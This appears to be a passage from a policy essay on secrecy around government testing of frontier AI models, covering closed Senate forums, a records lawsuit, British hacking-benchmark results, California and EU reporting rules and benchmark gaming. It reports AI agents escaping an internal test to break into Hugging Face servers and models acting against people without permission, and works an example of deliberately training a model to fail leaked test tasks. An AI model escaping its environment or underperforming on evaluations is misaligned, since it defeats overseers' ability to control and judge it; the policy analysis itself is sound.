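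In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy object to closed sessions more generally. They criticise the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Schumer held in 2023, where technology executives spoke to senators off the record and neither reporters nor the public could check their claims. The Senate never released a full record. Hickok and Rotenberg want public hearings early in the new Congress, with independent scientists, workers and teachers among the witnesses.

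They are right about the forums. An executive who tells senators that regulation would let China take the lead is making a political argument, and his critics should be able to hear and answer it. The same applies to the demonstration in May, which was closed but apparently not classified. Their objection is much weaker for a briefing on the classified benchmark, because a public hearing could not include the benchmark's tasks.

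Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the closed forums in part for the failure of several AI bills. They may be right, but Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and nobody knows how the bills would have fared after public hearings. The Senate can hold both public and closed sessions. The commission on the September 11 attacks, before which Rotenberg testified, held public hearings on intelligence failures and also read secret papers in private.

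### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms and the legal basis, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold. The group complained that the executive was choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, with no outside oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

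The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of the refusal is a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's letter of 30 October and its list of withheld records.

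By that account, the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages, totaling 46 pages, that told AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The government said those partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

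Customer lists are reasonable to protect. A bank on the list might also become a target for anyone trying to steal access to the model. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners, and outsiders could then judge whether the criteria favoured the administration's friends.

The grounds for withholding the framework are harder to follow. One was the exemption for properly classified information, but in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, after they had decided to keep it secret. The Obama administration's order on classification allows them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, provided a senior official takes part in the decision.

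The government took 12 weeks to refuse the request. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and a judge may take much longer than 12 weeks to rule.

### What Britain published

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests many of the same models and publishes results. It released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the public still could not use the model. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's hardest set of hacking exercises, which are meant for experts.

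The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the testers estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

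A reader can use these figures to judge how uncertain the 30% success rate is. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the model's true success rate were 10%, it would still succeed at least three times about 7% of the time. If the true rate were 60%, it would succeed three times or fewer about 5% of the time. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and a security manager should not treat 30% as a precise measurement. Members of the House committee who watched the live demonstration could not have worked this out from what they saw.

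When US Senator Ben Ray Luján asked Senate leaders in September to set up a special committee on AI, he also cited test results that the British government had made public. He said the tests showed models acting against people and organisations without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

The British institute decides what to publish, and readers cannot tell what it left out. Companies give it access voluntarily, so it has some reason not to offend them. It may also pass its more worrying findings to ministers in private, which would be sensible but would make the public record less complete than it looks.

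### Confidential reports in California and Europe

California and the European Union leave most testing to the companies and require them to report to officials. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

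Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Internal use matters because a company may run a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Companies covered by SB 53 must also publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may cut trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they cut and why. This requirement is close to Bok's rule that the powerful should have to justify their secrets.

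The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, usually before they put it on the market. They need to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law it is based on is binding.

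| | Who runs the tests | Who gets the confidential version | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order | The government, if the company agrees | Federal officials, and developers where officials think it appropriate | No benchmark results so far |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | The British government | Success rates and the main limits of the tests |
| California | The company | The Office of Emergency Services, in summary | A summary for each new model |
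| European Union | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | The AI Office | A summary if necessary |

Legislators do not automatically receive the confidential version under any of these systems. California officials may forward reports of serious incidents to the state legislature but do not have to. The European code does not provide for sending the companies' reports to the European Parliament.

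California and the European Union also depend on companies' accounts of their own products, much as British departments score the risks they are responsible for in the National Security Risk Assessment. The American order has the government do the testing, which is an improvement if the testers are competent and independent. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at a Commerce Department centre for AI standards to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). If that is right, readers have more reason to want the centre's findings in full, because they have less reason to trust a summary.

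### Can companies cheat on a published test?

If the tasks in a benchmark become public, they may end up in the text companies use to train models. A model can then learn the answers without getting better at hacking. This reason for secrecy is unusual, and would not apply to a flood forecast, for example, because publishing the forecast does not affect the flood.

Companies normally want high scores, but a company that wants to avoid a government review may prefer a low one. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, the review covers any model that solves more than 40% of them, and a company's model can solve 45%. If 50 of the tasks leak and the company trains the model to fail them, the model will solve about 67 of the other 150 and score 34%. A company that wanted a high score could instead train the model on the leaked answers and score about 59%, and the NSA could not judge from either score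 how dangerous the model is.

The concern that developers could train models to pass a test is a strong argument for keeping the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold too. It hardly applies to the results, because a company cannot train a model to pass just by knowing that its last model scored 45%. The British institute published success rates and a general description of its simulated attack, from which readers could learn a lot about the model without developers getting much to train on.

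The order allows officials to share assessments with developers. This should worry officials too, because developers are best placed to train a model on the tasks. If the NSA gives a company detailed results, withholding them from a congressional committee does not protect the benchmark.

### Offensive capability

A Semafor columnist partly defended the White House. He thought that secret testing would not inspire public confidence, but that the framework's real purpose was to give the government a head start. Early access could help with both attack and defence, which he thought a government would want to keep private anyway.

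He is right about some of the details. If a test shows that a model can break into a widely used brand of router, attackers can use the report until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. If a test shows that one model is much better than its rivals at breaking into power stations, a foreign spy service might also use that finding to decide which model to steal.

But an overall success rate reveals much less, and companies often announce such abilities themselves. Anthropic had already said publicly why it was holding back Mythos Preview. A foreign government that reads the announcement knows which company to watch, whether or not the NSA publishes a success rate.

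The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it attacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. When it finds that a model can exploit a software flaw, it may want to use the flaw before anyone repairs it. That can be a legitimate choice, but it gives the agency an interest in secrecy that a hospital running the same software does not share. A committee with access to the results could ask how many flaws the agency had reported to manufacturers and how many it had kept for its own use.

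Senator Warner has proposed replacing voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This would stop a company from withholding its most dangerous model from the testers. It would not by itself give the results to anyone outside the executive, and it would make the NSA's judgement more important.

### Evidence that belongs to the companies

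Companies own the models, and they know how their safeguards work and which customers have access. The order promises to protect their confidential information and intellectual property. The framework is voluntary, so a company could stop taking part if officials broke that promise. Publishing too much could therefore leave the government with less evidence.

This argument is better than the one about public alarm, especially while participation is voluntary. But Britain also depends on voluntary access, and as far as outsiders can tell, it kept Anthropic's cooperation after publishing a detailed result about the company's most sensitive model. Companies may even welcome a government's finding that their model is the best in the world at something.

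AI companies can also publish bad news. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI models, to investigate, and they published their own analysis the same day. The two organisations reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents had taken part. Protect Democracy points out that the public had all this information within about six weeks.

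But OpenAI decided whom to invite and what they could see, and senators who wanted more had to ask the company. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that in September Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen called on the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they would need to judge its models' risks. Van Hollen's request suggests he was not confident that the executive had that information, let alone Congress.

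### How quickly a result goes out of date

The results of a test of an AI model may matter for only a few months, because its developer and its rivals will soon release better models, whereas an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt will still be useful in ten years. Protect Democracy argues that new frontier models appear every few weeks or months, so information about the review process can be out of date within weeks. The group had reason to stress the urgency because it was arguing for a fast ruling, but its point is sound. If companies release a new model every two months and a committee gets each result after three months, every result it reads will be about a model that has already been replaced.

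Test results also go out of date quickly, which weakens the case for secrecy. Once a company has repaired a jailbreak and released two newer models, an attacker can learn almost nothing from the jailbreak's old success rate. The Federal Reserve withholds the names of banks that borrow from it for about two years, but a delay of a month or two would probably be enough for most AI test results. The government could publish a summary on the day the company releases the model to the public or when software makers have fixed the flaws the model found, whichever is later.

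A few results would need to stay secret for longer. If a test showed that a model could help an amateur make a lethal virus, the information would be dangerous for as long as anyone could obtain that model or a similar one. Even then, officials could tell a legislative committee immediately and tell the public in general terms that the model had exceeded a safety limit.

Outsiders can check some results by running their own tests after a model's release, but few have the money, computers and skills to do it well. Public versions of models also refuse many dangerous requests. According to the five senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack on its servers because American ones would not help enough. A researcher testing a released model would meet the same refusals and so could not measure what a thief might do with a copy that had no safeguards.

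Officials therefore cannot assume that others will catch their mistakes. If the NSA's test is too easy or its testers give up too soon, perhaps only the company and a few organisations like METR and the British institute could notice, and they would need access to both the model and the test. The five senators had asked whether independent experts could join the benchmarking. In November Senator John Hickenlooper listed third-party evaluation among his priorities for the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Outside evaluators could work under the same secrecy rules as the NSA's staff, as long as they could report directly to a committee when they disagreed with the result.
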